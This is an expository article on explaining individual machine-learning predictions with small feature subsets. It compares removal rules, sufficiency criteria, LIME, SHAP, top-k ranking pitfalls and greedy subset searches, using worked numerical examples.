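# Explaining a single prediction with a few features: how short, informative subsets are chosen

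## What it means to explain one prediction by a few features

A machine-learning model makes a prediction from input variables called *features*, such as the columns of a table, the pixels of an image, or the words of a text. A model can use hundreds or thousands of features, and a full account of a single prediction would have to describe how each one moved the output, both alone and in combination with the others. Such an account would be too long to read, so researchers have built methods that report only a few features for each prediction.

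The methods belong to explainable AI, the branch of machine learning concerned with why a model gave a particular answer. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe such explanations as typically *post hoc*, meaning that the model already exists and the person explaining it may only be able to send it inputs and observe its outputs. Building a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree, is a different approach.

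The method takes a model f and one *instance* x, the input whose prediction is to be explained, and should return a small subset S of the features. A reader who learns only the values of the features in S should know most of what determined f(x). *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced this task as *instancewise feature selection*, along with L2X, a neural network that learns to pick the features.

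Ordinary feature selection, an older problem, picks one set of features for a whole dataset, and the finished model uses only those. People do this to make models generalise better, to save on data collection, or to avoid holding personal data they do not need. With p features there are 2^p possible subsets, about a billion for p = 30. Vidal and Ferry note that choosing the best one is NP-hard even for linear regression, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Explaining one prediction involves the same number of possible subsets, but the model stays as it is, and the right subset can change from one instance to the next.

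Chen, Song and colleagues built a synthetic dataset to show the difference between choosing features once for a whole dataset and choosing them for each instance. The first feature is a *switch feature*, which determines whether the label depends on features 2 to 5 or features 6 to 9, according to how the first feature was generated. A set chosen for the whole dataset must contain all nine features, but five are enough for any given instance, and including the other four would be misleading.

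Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability as statistical inference*, distinguish explaining a model from explaining the data. Explaining a model means finding the fewest features that recreate the output it gives on the full input, while explaining the data means finding the fewest that predict the true outcome. Suppose a model refuses a loan to someone who would have repaid it. The features behind the refusal explain the model, but the features that predict whether such people repay explain the data, and these may suggest that the person would repay. The two kinds of explanation can be mixed by accident. Senetaire and colleagues point out that if someone freezes a classifier and then trains a feature-picker against the true labels, the result describes the picker and classifier working together, not how the classifier reached its own output.

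### Taking features away

Testing whether a subset S is enough requires running the model with only the values in S. Most models cannot do this because they need a number for every feature, and no number means "unknown". *Removal* is the rule for replacing the values of the features outside S.

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found 26 explanation methods that rest on such a rule. They write the result as a function F(x_S), the output when only the values in S are available. Under most rules, F equals the original output f(x) when S contains every feature. They count a rule as removal only if F does not depend on the hidden values. This excludes some popular practices, such as the blurring that several image methods use to hide pixels, because ablurred mountain is still recognizable.

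The simplest rule is a fixed baseline, which replaces every removed feature with a preset value, such as zero, a grey pixel, or the feature's average. This takes one query per subset, but the choice of baseline affects the explanation. Suppose a photograph has a black sky, stored as zeros, and the classifier labels it "night" because of the sky. Setting the sky to zero changes nothing, so a method with a zero baseline will never identify the sky as a reason for the prediction.

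*Marginal removal* gives the removed features values drawn from the data without regard to the features that are kept. In practice one takes a random row of the dataset, overwrites the columns in S with the instance's own values, runs the model, and averages over many rows. Writing R for the features outside S, the rule is

F(x_S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)].

*Conditional removal* gives the removed features values drawn from the data given the values of the features that are kept. The average now runs only over cases that agree with the instance on S:

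F(x_S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

This is much harder to compute. If S holds several features, or even one continuous feature, the dataset may have no row that matches the instance on those features, and one has to model the missing values. Covert and colleagues list attempts to do this with Gaussian and related parametric distributions, neural networks that generate plausible values, and averages over similar rows.

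Another way to remove features conditionally, without modelling the data, is to train a second network to reproduce f's output on the full input from a copy with random features blanked out. Covert and colleagues prove that, for the usual loss functions, the best possible network of this kind outputs the conditional average. Blanking out features while training the original model gives a similar result. Both methods require the choice of blanked-out features to be independent of the input. L2X does not meet this requirement, because its second network is trained only on the subsets that the feature-picker chose for each input.

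### Three features, two answers

A small example shows how much depends on the rule. Three features each take the value 0 or 1 with equal chance. Feature x2 always equals x1, and x3 is independent of both. The model is

f = x1 + x2 + 1.5·x3,

and the instance is (1, 1, 1), for which the model outputs 3.5. Over the whole dataset its average output is 1.75.

If we keep only x1 and apply marginal removal, the model receives x1 = 1 and random values for the other features. On average, x2 then contributes 0.5 and x3 contributes 0.75, so the total is 2.25. If we keep only x3, the total is 0.5 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.5. This is closer to 3.5, so x3 is the best single feature.

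Under conditional removal, if x1 is 1, then x2 must also be 1, so keeping only x1 gives 1 + 1 + 0.75 = 2.75. Keeping only x3 still gives 2.5, because x3 carries no information about the other two. The best single feature is now x1, tied with its copy x2.

| Features kept | Baseline of 0 | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| x1 | 1 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
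| x2 | 1 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| x3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| x1 and x2 | 2 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| x1 and x3 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| x2 and x3 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| all three | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Both answers are correct for the same model and instance. Marginal removal favours x3 because it has the largest weight in the formula. Conditional removal favours x1 because knowing x1 reveals two terms of the sum. The two methods also disagree about longer lists. With conditional removal, x1 and x3 together recover the full 3.5, so x2 is a *redundant feature*, one that adds nothing about the prediction once the others are known. Only the complete list reaches 3.5 with marginal removal.

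### Sufficient, necessary, informative

So far "most of what determined the output" has meant closeness to f(x). *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, a 2024 paper of that title, turns this into two definitions, each with a tolerance ε. A subset S is *sufficient* if its values alone keep the prediction the same or nearly the same:

|f(x) − F(x_S)| ≤ ε.

S is *necessary* if removing it takes the prediction back to the model's average output:

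|F(x_R) − average output| ≤ ε.

A subset can be sufficient without being necessary, as the running example shows under conditional removal with a tolerance of 0.75. Feature x1 alone is sufficient, since it gives an output of 2.75, which is within 0.75 of 3.5. But removing x1 and keeping the other two features leaves the output at 3.5, because x2 is a copy of x1. Bringing the output within 0.75 of the average requires removing both x1 and x2, which leaves x3 and an output of 2.5. A necessary subset therefore has to include x2, even though a sufficient subset can leave it out.

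The same paper, *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, proposes searching for a subset with both properties by minimising a weighted sum of the two errors. It also bounds the length of the resulting list. If the tolerance is below half the distance between f(x) and the average output, and the sufficient and necessary subsets each stay within tolerance when any features are added, then some subset has both properties. Its size is at least that of the larger subset and less than the sum of the two sizes. In the example, {x1, x2} is both sufficient and necessary at a tolerance of 0.75. This list looks odd to a human reader because it names the same fact twice and leaves out x3. Most methods that aim at short lists require only sufficiency, which already determines how they treat duplicates.

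A sufficient subset can be short in two ways. It is *smallest* if no other sufficient subset has fewer features, and, more weakly, *minimal* if removing any one of its features would make it insufficient.

Closeness in output is also not the only yardstick. Many classifiers return probabilities over several labels, and for these it is natural to ask how much the features in S reduce uncertainty about the label. *Mutual information* measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For variables X and Y it is

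I(X; Y) = E[log( p(x, y) / (p(x)·p(y)) )],

which is zero when the two are independent. Chen, Song and colleagues look for the rule that maps each instance to a subset S so as to make I(X_S; Y) as large as possible, with Y drawn from the model's own output probabilities.

That is an average over the whole dataset, and an explanation concerns one instance. The link is a theorem in the same paper. The best rule picks, separately for each x, the subset that minimises the expected value of log(1 / p(Y | x_S)), where Y follows the model's full prediction p(Y | x). This quantity is the average surprise at the model's answers for someone who has seen only x_S. It splits into two parts. One is the uncertainty in the model's full prediction, which no choice of S can change. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p(Y | x_S) to p(Y | x), a measure of how far apart two probability distributions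 are, which is zero only when they coincide. Maximising mutual information therefore comes down to making the KL divergence small for every instance, and a perfect subset is one for which

p(y | x_S) = p(y | x) for every label y.

This reading holds as long as the choice of features does not itself give the answer away, a failure known as *leakage*.

The criterion has conditional removal built in, since p(y | x_S) is by definition the distribution of y given the kept values. Covert and colleagues could find precise information-theoretic interpretations of removal-based methods only when the methods remove features conditionally. The criterion also differs from closeness, as the running example shows. The model has four equally likely outputs, 0, 1.5, 2 and 3.5, so there are two bits of uncertainty. Learning that x1 = 1 leaves 2 and 3.5, and learning that x3 = 1 leaves 1.5 and 3.5. Each removes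 one bit, so x1 and x3 tie, even though conditional removal put x1 ahead when the measure was distance from 3.5. Mutual information depends on which outputs remain possible, not on how far apart they are, so it suits class labels better than prices or risk scores. The two measures agree on perfect subsets here, since {x1, x3} and {x2, x3} each determine the output completely.

### The price of one more feature

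Under most of these measures the full list of features scores best or ties for best, so something has to force the list to be short. There are two common ways of doing it. One fixes the size k in advance and looks for the best subset with exactly k features. The other lets the size vary and charges for it: it maximises the quality of the subset minus λ|S|, where |S| is the number of features in S and λ is the price of each. (A third form turns the problem round and looks for the fewest features that reach a set quality, which is the search for a smallest sufficient subset.)

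A fixed k is easy to explain to a user, and Chen, Song and colleagues think the choice of k is best left to that user. But it gives every instance a list of the same length. If k is five, the list includes four unnecessary features when one feature decides the prediction, and leaves out five relevant ones, without indicating it, when ten do. A penalty lets the length vary between instances, but λ has no natural unit, and Senetaire and colleagues report that a good value is hard to find in practice.

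With a penalty on length, some lengths may never be chosen. Suppose the quality of a subset in the running example is minus its distance from 3.5. Under marginal removal, the best subsets of zero, one, two and three features miss by 1.75, 1, 0.5 and 0. The best choice is all three features when λ is below 0.5, only x3 when λ is between 0.5 and 0.75, and no features when λ is above 0.75. A pair never wins outright, although setting k = 2 would produce one. Under conditional removal, the misses are 1.75, 0.75, 0 and 0, and a pair wins for every λ below 0.75. At λ = 0.6, the explanation is therefore x3 under marginal removal, but either x1 and x3 or x2 and x3 under conditional removal.

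### Which removal rule is right

Researchers have argued for years about which removal rule to use, mostly in connection with *Shapley values*, which score each feature by its average effect on the output over all orders in which features can be added. Subsets also need a removal rule, so the same arguments apply to them.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) make the clearest case for marginal removal in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They treat the model as a device whose inputs cause its output. To learn what an input does, they set it to a value and let the other inputs vary as they normally would, regardless of that value. This is an intervention in the causal-inference sense, and the model's average output under it is exactly the formula for marginal removal. The argument doesn't require knowing what causes what in the world, because it concerns only the numbers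 fed into the model.

Their example is a model f(x1, x2) = x1 in which x2 is a copy of x1. The model does not use x2. Yet at the instance (1, 1), keeping only x2 under conditional removal gives an output of 1, the model's exact prediction, so {x2} counts as a sufficient subset. Under the same removal method, x2 has a Shapley value of 1/4, the same as x1. Under marginal removal, keeping only x2 gives 1/2, the average output, and x2 gets no credit. A list that names only x2 would mislead someone who wants to know what the model depends on.

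The objection to marginal removal is that it evaluates the model on inputs that never occur. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) gives the example of teenage grandmothers. In the running example, keeping x1 = 1 and drawing x2 at random gives x2 = 0 half the time, a combination absent from the data. This is harmless for a sum, but a flexible model hasn't been trained on such inputs, so its output there can be arbitrary. For example, adding the term (x1 − x2)² to the running example's formula gives a new model that agrees with the old one on every input that can occur, because the term is zero whenever x1 equals x2. Under marginal removal, keeping x1 now gives 2.75 instead of 2.25, while keeping x3 still gives 2.5. The best single feature changes from x3 to x1 because of the model's output on inputs that never occur. Conditional removal gives both models the same explanation.

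Covert and colleagues also argue from probability theory. If F(x_S) is meant to be the model's estimate of the answer given only x_S, then the estimates for different subsets must be consistent with each other under the laws of probability. They prove that, for a given distribution of the data, only conditional removal achieves this. Marginal removal does so only if the features are independent. They accept that conditional removal can make unused features look important, and they suggest other rules for readers who care about the model's mechanism.

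Whether impossible inputs matter depends partly on who wants the explanation. *Rational Shapley Values* points out that someone who only wants to recover the model's decision boundary may not mind them, and that a regulator may want to know how a deployed system behaves on strange inputs.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compared the two rules on real data. They trained a linear model on US health-survey records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Marginal Shapley values gave body mass index no credit, while conditional ones gave it some and reduced the credit given to the features in the model. Crediting an omitted feature can be useful, because a model may rely on stand-ins for a sensitive attribute that its builders excluded on purpose,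 though Chen and colleagues concede that a plain analysis of correlations would also reveal the stand-ins. However, if body mass index appears on a list of only three or four features, it displaces a feature that is in the model.

They then set up one task to suit each rule. In the first, they predicted loan defaults and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value. They reset up to ten features to their averages in that order and tracked the predicted risk. Resetting features in the marginal order lowered the risk much faster, but this result was almost guaranteed, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. In a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the model's score changes when that feature is reset to its average.

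In the second task, Chen, Janizek and colleagues took gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They fitted a Lasso, a regression that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and discard the others. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 true genes than the marginal ranking because it gave credit to genes that the Lasso had discarded. But the Elastic Net, another regression, spreads its weight over correlated genes, so marginal values then spread the credit too. Some of the advantage of conditional removal in this task therefore came from compensating for the choice of model. The researchers conclude that the right rule depends on the application, and that fidelity to the model is the better aim for most uses of explainable AI.

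The marginal answer seems right for someone who wants to contest a decision or debug a program, provided the model behaves sensibly on the odd inputs that marginal removal creates. For someone who wants to know which few facts would let a person predict the output, the conditional answer is the one to report, even if it includes features the model doesn't use. Readers can't tell which of these questions a list of features answers unless they know the removal rule behind it.

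*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice a source of controversy, and Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, decline to name one correct notion of relevance. They start by defining irrelevance. A feature is functionally irrelevant if the model's output never changes with it, and statistically irrelevant, in the conditional sense, if it adds no information about the outcome once all other features are known. In the running example, x2 is functionally relevant, with a coefficient of 1, but adds no information once x1 is known. In the example of Janzing and colleagues, x2 is functionally irrelevant but predicts the output perfectly by itself. Raskutti and colleagues conclude from such cases that nobody should benchmark two methods against each other without knowing that both target the same notion of relevance. Suppose a test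 marks x3 as the correct single feature for the instance (1, 1, 1). A method that removes features conditionally and picks the one whose output comes closest to 3.5 would fail that test even if it made no mistake.

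## Keeping the top few from a ranked list of scores

The most common way to get a short explanation is to score every feature, sort the scores, and report the k highest. Chen, Tang and Allen (2025), in *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking*, call this the typical heuristic for ranking features over a whole dataset, and they object that it uses data and computation on features nobody will look at. People explain single predictions in the same way, often without a rule for choosing k. Kim, Lee and Seo (2024), in *CLE-SH*, reviewed recent papers that used SHAP, a popular scoring tool, and found that in many of them the researchers had chosen a limited number of "important" features subjectively.

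### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). A linear model is easy to read because it has one weight per feature, and LIME assumes that a complicated model behaves roughly like a linear one near a single instance. LIME treats the instance as a set of parts that can be present or absent, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image. It then takes four steps.

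1. It perturbs the instance. Each sample keeps a random number of randomly chosen parts and removes the rest, by deleting words or greying out patches. The model gives an output f(z) for each sample z.
2. It weights each sample by its closeness to the instance x, using π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²). D is a distance, and σ sets how fast the weight falls as samples get further away.
3. It chooses K features with a Lasso, a linear regression that charges for the total absolute size of its weights. A high charge keeps every weight at zero. As the charge falls, features enter the regression, and LIME stops when it has K of them.
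4. It refits an ordinary linear model g on those K features alone, minimising the sum of π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² over the samples. The refit matters because the Lasso's charge shrinks the weights it keeps.

The result is a list of K features with signed weights. In one example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the explanation lists "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for it and "no fatigue" as evidence against. With 5,000 samples, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees, and about ten minutes to explain one from a large image classifier.

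Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's explanations on models whose important features they already knew. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews so that no prediction used more than ten words, then counted how many of those words a ten-word LIME explanation contained. On average it contained over 90% of them, for both kinds of model and both datasets. A greedy method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because removing a single word often left the prediction unchanged. But LIME's list had room for every word the model used, so the test doesn't show whether LIME would choose the right three words for a shorter list.

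### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents a method called SHAP, which treats the features as the players and the prediction as the winnings.

With p features, a feature's average effect on F over all orders is

φ_i = Σ_T [ |T|!·(p − |T| − 1)! / p! ] · [ F(x_{T∪{i}}) − F(x_T) ],

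where T runs over every subset that leaves out feature i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in T come before i.

In the running example, f = x1 + x2 + 1.5·x3 with x2 a copy of x1, the three features can be added in six orders. Under conditional removal, x1 raises the output by 1 if it comes before x2 and by 0 if it comes after. Each case occurs in three orders, so x1 scores 0.5, and so does x2. Feature x3 raises the output by 0.75 in every order, so it scores 0.75. Marginal removal gives the same three scores, but each feature adds the same amount in every order. The scores sum to 1.75, which is the prediction of 3.5 minus the average output of 1.75.

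Lundberg and Lee call this summing property *local accuracy*. They add *missingness*, which gives an absent feature a score of zero, and *consistency*, which means that a feature's score cannot fall if the model changes so that the feature's effect grows or stays the same in every combination. Shapley values are the only additive scores with all three properties. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this uniqueness holds only for a fixed F, so it doesn't determine which removal rule to use.

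An exact calculation needs F for all 2^p subsets, and Vidal and Ferry note that the problem is NP-hard in general. Lundberg and Lee's approximation, Kernel SHAP, is a close relative of LIME: it samples subsets, runs the model on them, and fits a weighted linear regression. To recover Shapley values, a sample that keeps s of the p features must have the weight

(p − 1) / (C(p, s)·s·(p − s)),

where C(p, s) is the number of subsets of size s. With ten features, a sample that keeps one feature or nine gets 70 times the weight of a sample that keeps five. The regression must also have no penalty on complexity, which is the very thing that keeps LIME's list short.

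The usual practice is to compute all the scores and then shorten the list. SHAP's *waterfall plot* charts one prediction, starting at the average output and moving up or down by each feature's score. The software sorts the features by absolute score, shows ten rows by default, and merges the smallest scores into the last row. Other software shortens the list during the calculation. Seldon's *KernelSHAP* has an option that adds a Lasso-style penalty to the regression to return a set number of effects, such as ten. With this penalty, the theorem no longer guarantees that the results are Shapley values.

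Ranked lists of scores are long unless they are cut. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) compared SHAP with a tool that finds minimal subsets, on three tasks that involve detecting attacks on mobile networks. In one task with 92 features, SHAP gave positive scores to 20–25 features per prediction, while a single minimal subset had 6–15. In another task with 83 features, SHAP gave positive scores to 16–20, while a minimal subset had 4–6. If the SHAP list were cut to the same length, its features would not necessarily be the ones in the minimal subset.

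### Why the k highest scores can miss the best k features

In the running example, feature x3 has the highest Shapley value under both removal rules, but the best single feature under conditional removal is x1.

Averaging over orders causes this. Knowing x1 adds 1 when x2 is unknown, but x1's score is half that because the average includes the orders in which x2 comes first. Those orders are irrelevant to choosing a single feature, since x1 would be listed without x2. With two features the problem disappears in this example, since x3 and either copy give the exact output.

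*MinShap* (2026) gives an example in which reporting the top two features includes a redundant one. Three features form a chain in which x1 influences x2, x2 influences x3, and only x3 directly influences the outcome. Once x3 is known, x1 and x2 add no information, but both have positive Shapley values because they add information in the orders where they come before x3. These scores measure importance over the whole dataset rather than for a single prediction, but they are averaged over orders in the same way.

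Top-k lists can also go wrong when the features are independent. One example is a model that computes the exclusive-or (XOR) of two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal chance, so that it outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The average output is 0.5 and stays there if only one feature is known, but knowing both determines the output. When the output is 1, each feature gets a Shapley value of 0.25. This improves on testing features one at a time, which would give neither any credit, but the scores don't show that each feature is useless without the other.

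Now add a third independent feature, so that

f = XOR(x1, x2) + 0.6·x3,

and take the instance (1, 0, 1), where the output is 1.6 and the average is 0.8. The Shapley values are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.3. A top-two list therefore contains x3 and one half of the XOR pair. The model's output given those two features is 1.1, exactly what x3 gives by itself, so the second place on the list is wasted. Features x1 and x2 together give 1.3, which is closer to 1.6 than any other pair gets.

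Changing the score would not fix this. The best single feature is x3, but the best pair excludes x3, so no ranking of the three features gives the best subset at both lengths.

One response is to score pairs as well as single features. In the experiments in *shapiq* (2024), which presents a software library for computing such scores, adding pairs made the explanations considerably better at reproducing the model's outputs on subsets of features. In the XOR example, the pair would get its own score. But the list of scores becomes much longer, since 100 features form 4,950 pairs, and someone still has to decide which pairs to show.

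Estimating Shapley values more accurately doesn't solve this problem either. In *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025) look only for the k features with the highest scores, which requires knowing which of two features scores higher but not estimating every score well. Their method draws a random subset and measures how much the output changes when each feature joins or leaves it. This compares all the features on nearly the same subsets, so much of the sampling noise should cancel in the differences between them. They found that methods that estimate all the scores well don't necessarily find the top k well, or vice versa. But their target is the set of k features whose Shapley values have the largest *sum*. In the XOR example, that set is x3 with either x1 or x2, with a sum of 0.55, so even a perfect search would miss the best pair.

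### "Very good" and "nice"

Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, argue that Shapley values and minimal sufficient subsets answer different questions, and that both can be correct about the same prediction. Their example is a model that scores the sentiment of a film review by four rules, applied in order:

- if the review contains "very good", output 0.9;
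- otherwise, if it contains "nice", output 0.7;
- otherwise, if it contains "good", output 0.6;
- otherwise, output 0.

The review is "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", and the model outputs 0.9. The only minimal sufficient subset is {"very", "good"}. The Shapley values depend on what each word adds in different orders. "Good" adds 0.6 if it comes first, 0.9 if only "very" precedes it, nothing if only "nice" does, and 0.2 if both do. "Very" adds nothing unless "good" precedes it, in which case it adds 0.3, or 0.2 if "nice" also precedes it.

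| Word | Shapley value | In the minimal sufficient subset? |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0.417 | yes |
| nice | 0.367 | no |
| very | 0.117 | yes |

The two highest scores belong to "good" and "nice", and a review with only those words gets 0.7. Camburu and colleagues don't regard this as an error. If "good" is removed from the review, the model uses "nice" instead and outputs 0.7, whereas "very" alone contributes nothing. The Shapley value averages a word's importance across all such altered reviews. The minimal subset concerns the review as written, where the model never uses the rule about "nice".

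*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) is more critical. It counts a feature as irrelevant if no minimal sufficient subset contains it, and reports cases in which irrelevant features outrank relevant ones even though the Shapley values are exact. "Nice" and "very" in the film review are an example. Whether such cases make the scores inadequate depends on whether one accepts this definition of relevance. Someone who wants to know how the model would treat a slightly different review has reason not to accept it.

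Minimal subsets can also mislead, because they can leave out features that cancel each other. Another of Camburu and colleagues' models adds up the sentiment about each aspect of a beer, and it gives a review with an "amazing appearance", a "good smell" and a "bad taste" the top score of 1. The smell adds 0.6 and the taste subtracts 0.6. The minimal subset is therefore {"amazing", "appearance"}, which doesn't show that the reviewer disliked the taste. The Shapley scores do include "bad", at −0.23, but they don't make it clear that smell and taste cancel exactly.

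But a ranking can also drop the word responsible for the prediction. A third model rates only the smell, and it attaches each opinion to the nearest aspect. For "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell" it outputs −0.3 because of "peculiar". If "Tastes" is hidden, "horrible" attaches to the smell, so "Tastes" gets a large score because it prevents a mistake that only happens when words are missing. The top two words by absolute score are "smell" and "Tastes". With only these visible, the model outputs 0, the same as for a blank review. The pair {"peculiar", "smell"} gives the full −0.3.

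Camburu and colleagues suggest showing both the scores and a minimal subset. For the review "The movie was good, it was actually nice", the scores are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good", but they don't show whether the prediction requires both words. The minimal subset, {"nice"}, shows that "nice" alone is enough. It omits "good", whose score shows that it would have counted if "nice" had been absent.

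### The case for scores

Scores have practical advantages over a bare subset. They only need to be calculated once for all values of k, and a reader who asks for a fourth feature keeps the first three. In contrast, the best subsets of size k and k + 1 can have no features in common, as in the XOR example. A score's sign also shows whether a feature counts for or against the prediction. Even a crude list can be enough to reveal a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers.

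Lundberg and Lee also argue that Shapley values match human intuition. They told participants a story in which three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together won $5 because the highest score was 5. Participants most often divided the money as Shapley values do, giving the men $3, $2 and nothing. A minimal sufficient subset would include only the first man. But the participants were asked to divide credit, which is the problem Shapley values were designed to solve. If they had been asked whose score was enough to win the $5, the most common answer might well have been the first man alone.

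*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for flexible models, scores such as SHAP's can be no better than guessing at how the output responds to a small change in a feature. In a model with one feature, for example, the feature's Shapley value is the output minus the average output, which can be the same whether the output is rising or falling at that point. So the output may fall when a feature with a positive score increases, and the model may still use a feature with a score of zero. The second problem matters especially for a top-k list, which drops features with low scores on the assumption that they are unimportant.

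Scores that add up to the prediction also do not necessarily predict the model's output when it sees only part of the input. *SPEX* (2025) tested this on text by hiding words and comparing the model's outputs with those the scores implied. SHAP became less accurate as the texts grew longer. LIME did better than SHAP, and so did Banzhaf values, which average a feature's effect over all subsets with equal weight.

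### Reporting what the cut leaves out

Recent work tries to produce short lists directly, without cutting down a ranked list at the end. *Beyond Additivity* (2025) objects to Lasso-style penalties because they often pick the wrong features when features are correlated. Its alternative, Sparse Isotonic Shapley Regression, directly controls how many scores are nonzero and also learns a monotone rescaling of the output under which the scores add up better. In the paper's experiments, this gave more stable scores and identified the relevant features. The method can't reproduce XOR, though, because when neither feature alone moves the output, an additive account gives both a score of zero, and these can't add up to the pair's effect. Sparsity doesn't guarantee a readable result either. In the audit described in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), professional analysts consistently rated one Shapley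 variant confusing although it gave the sparsest explanations.

The simplest way to account for omitted features is to report the sum of their scores, as the merged row of the waterfall plot does. But positive and negative scores can cancel in that sum. If ten omitted features score +0.1 each and ten score −0.1 each, the merged row shows zero, just as it would if the model used none of the twenty. Reporting the number of omitted features, with separate totals for the positive and negative scores, would distinguish the two cases and take only one more line.

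The remainder also doesn't measure how good the short list is. In the XOR example, the average output plus the top two scores comes to 1.35, but the model's output given only those two features is 1.1. In the film review, the scores of "good" and "nice" add up to 0.78, but the two words by themselves produce 0.7. So it helps to evaluate F once more on the listed features alone and print the result beside the full prediction. For the film review, the reader would see 0.7 next to 0.9 and know that something was missing.

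## Searching for a smallest sufficient subset, one input at a time

Running the model on a subset of features alone can also be a way to choose the list, by trying one subset after another and keeping the shortest whose prediction is close enough to the full prediction. With more than a few dozen features, there are too many subsets to try, so practical methods are greedy. They add or remove one feature at a time, making whichever change looks best at each step.

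### Masking the least useful feature first

*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) introduced the *sufficient input subset*. The user sets a threshold τ that defines the decision, such as a probability of 0.7 for the digit 4, and the method searches in two passes for a small subset S with F(x_S) ≥ τ. Sufficiency here is one-sided, since the output may rise above f(x) but must not fall below τ. The method replaces each removed feature with a fixed baseline, its average in the data.

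1. The backward pass starts with all the features. It tries masking each remaining feature in turn and permanently masks the one whose loss leaves the output highest. It repeats this until every feature is masked, and records the order.
2. The second pass starts from the fully masked input and puts the features back in reverse order, so the last one masked returns first. It stops as soon as the output reaches τ.

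The backward pass continues after the output first drops below τ, because the output can rise back above it. On one handwritten 9, the network's confidence fell below 0.7 and then rose again as the search removed more pixels. Stopping at the first drop might have been quicker, but it would have given a much larger subset than the full search found.

With p features, the backward pass needs p queries for its first step, p − 1 for the next, and so on, for a total of p(p + 1)/2. A digit image of 28 by 28 pixels takes 307,720 queries, although those within one step can run in parallel. Masking the subset found and searching again gives further, non-overlapping subsets for the same instance.

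The result is always minimal in the sense defined earlier. If the output stayed at τ or above without one of the features, the backward pass would have reached a smaller sufficient subset, and the second pass would have stopped there. But removing two features at once might still leave a sufficient subset, and a completely different subset might be smaller. The method returns nothing when the output for the average input is already at τ or above, because no particular feature is then responsible for the decision.

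Carter and colleagues tested the method on neural networks that predict a beer reviewer's ratings for aroma, appearance and palate from the text of the review. They compared it with three ways of ranking words: LIME, Integrated Gradients (which scores features from the model's gradients), and the change in output when each word is masked alone. For each ranking, they added words from the top until the prediction passed the same threshold. The table gives the median length of the resulting lists, as a share of the review.

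| How the words were ordered | Aroma | Appearance | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward selection | 3.9% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Masking each word by itself | 5.1% | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| LIME | 7.2% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 7.7% | 3.7% | 3.2% |

Backward selection was bound to do well here, since it is the only one of the four methods that searches for short sufficient lists. Its advantage was largest in the worst cases. The longest aroma list covered 17% of a review with backward selection, 84% with LIME and 90% with Integrated Gradients. Masking each word individually did nearly as well, with the longest list covering 18%, and it needs only about p queries to rank the words.

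### Forward or backward

Forward search starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that raises the output most. It needs far fewer queries when the list is short. For example, choosing five of 784 pixels takes 3,910 queries. It can miss a feature that matters only in combination with another.

The earlier model f = XOR(x1, x2) + 0.6·x3 shows the problem. At the instance (1, 0, 1) its output is 1.6, and its average output is 0.8. Suppose τ is 1.2. Forward search adds x3 first, which brings the output to 1.1. Adding either x1 or x2 next leaves the output at 1.1, so the search picks one arbitrarily, then adds the other and ends up with all three features. Backward search starts from the complete input. Masking x3 lowers the output to 1.3, while masking x1 or x2 lowers it to 1.1, so the search removes x3 and returns x1 and x2, the smallest sufficient subset.

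Carter and colleagues prefer backward search because it tests features together with the others that remain. But it can also miss the smallest subset. If τ is 1, x3 is enough alone, since it gives an output of 1.1. Backward search masks x3 in its first step, so it returns x1 and x2. Neither can be dropped, but the list is twice as long as necessary. Forward search finds x3 immediately. After a backward search, a forward search up to the same length takes little extra computation, and one can report the shorter list.

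Carter and colleagues show that backward selection, a greedy search, finds the best subset when the model is an increasing function of a weighted sum, as in logistic regression. Each feature adds a fixed amount to the sum regardless of which others are present, so the search returns the subset with the highest output for its size, and no smaller subset is sufficient.

They also consider models that take the minimum or maximum over separate groups of features. A minimum behaves like a logical AND, and the search returns all the groups together. A maximum behaves like an OR, and the search finds each group, starting with the one with the highest output, which may not be the smallest. For example, if τ is 0.9, five words together give 0.99, and another word alone gives 0.95, the search returns the five words first, even though the single word would be enough.

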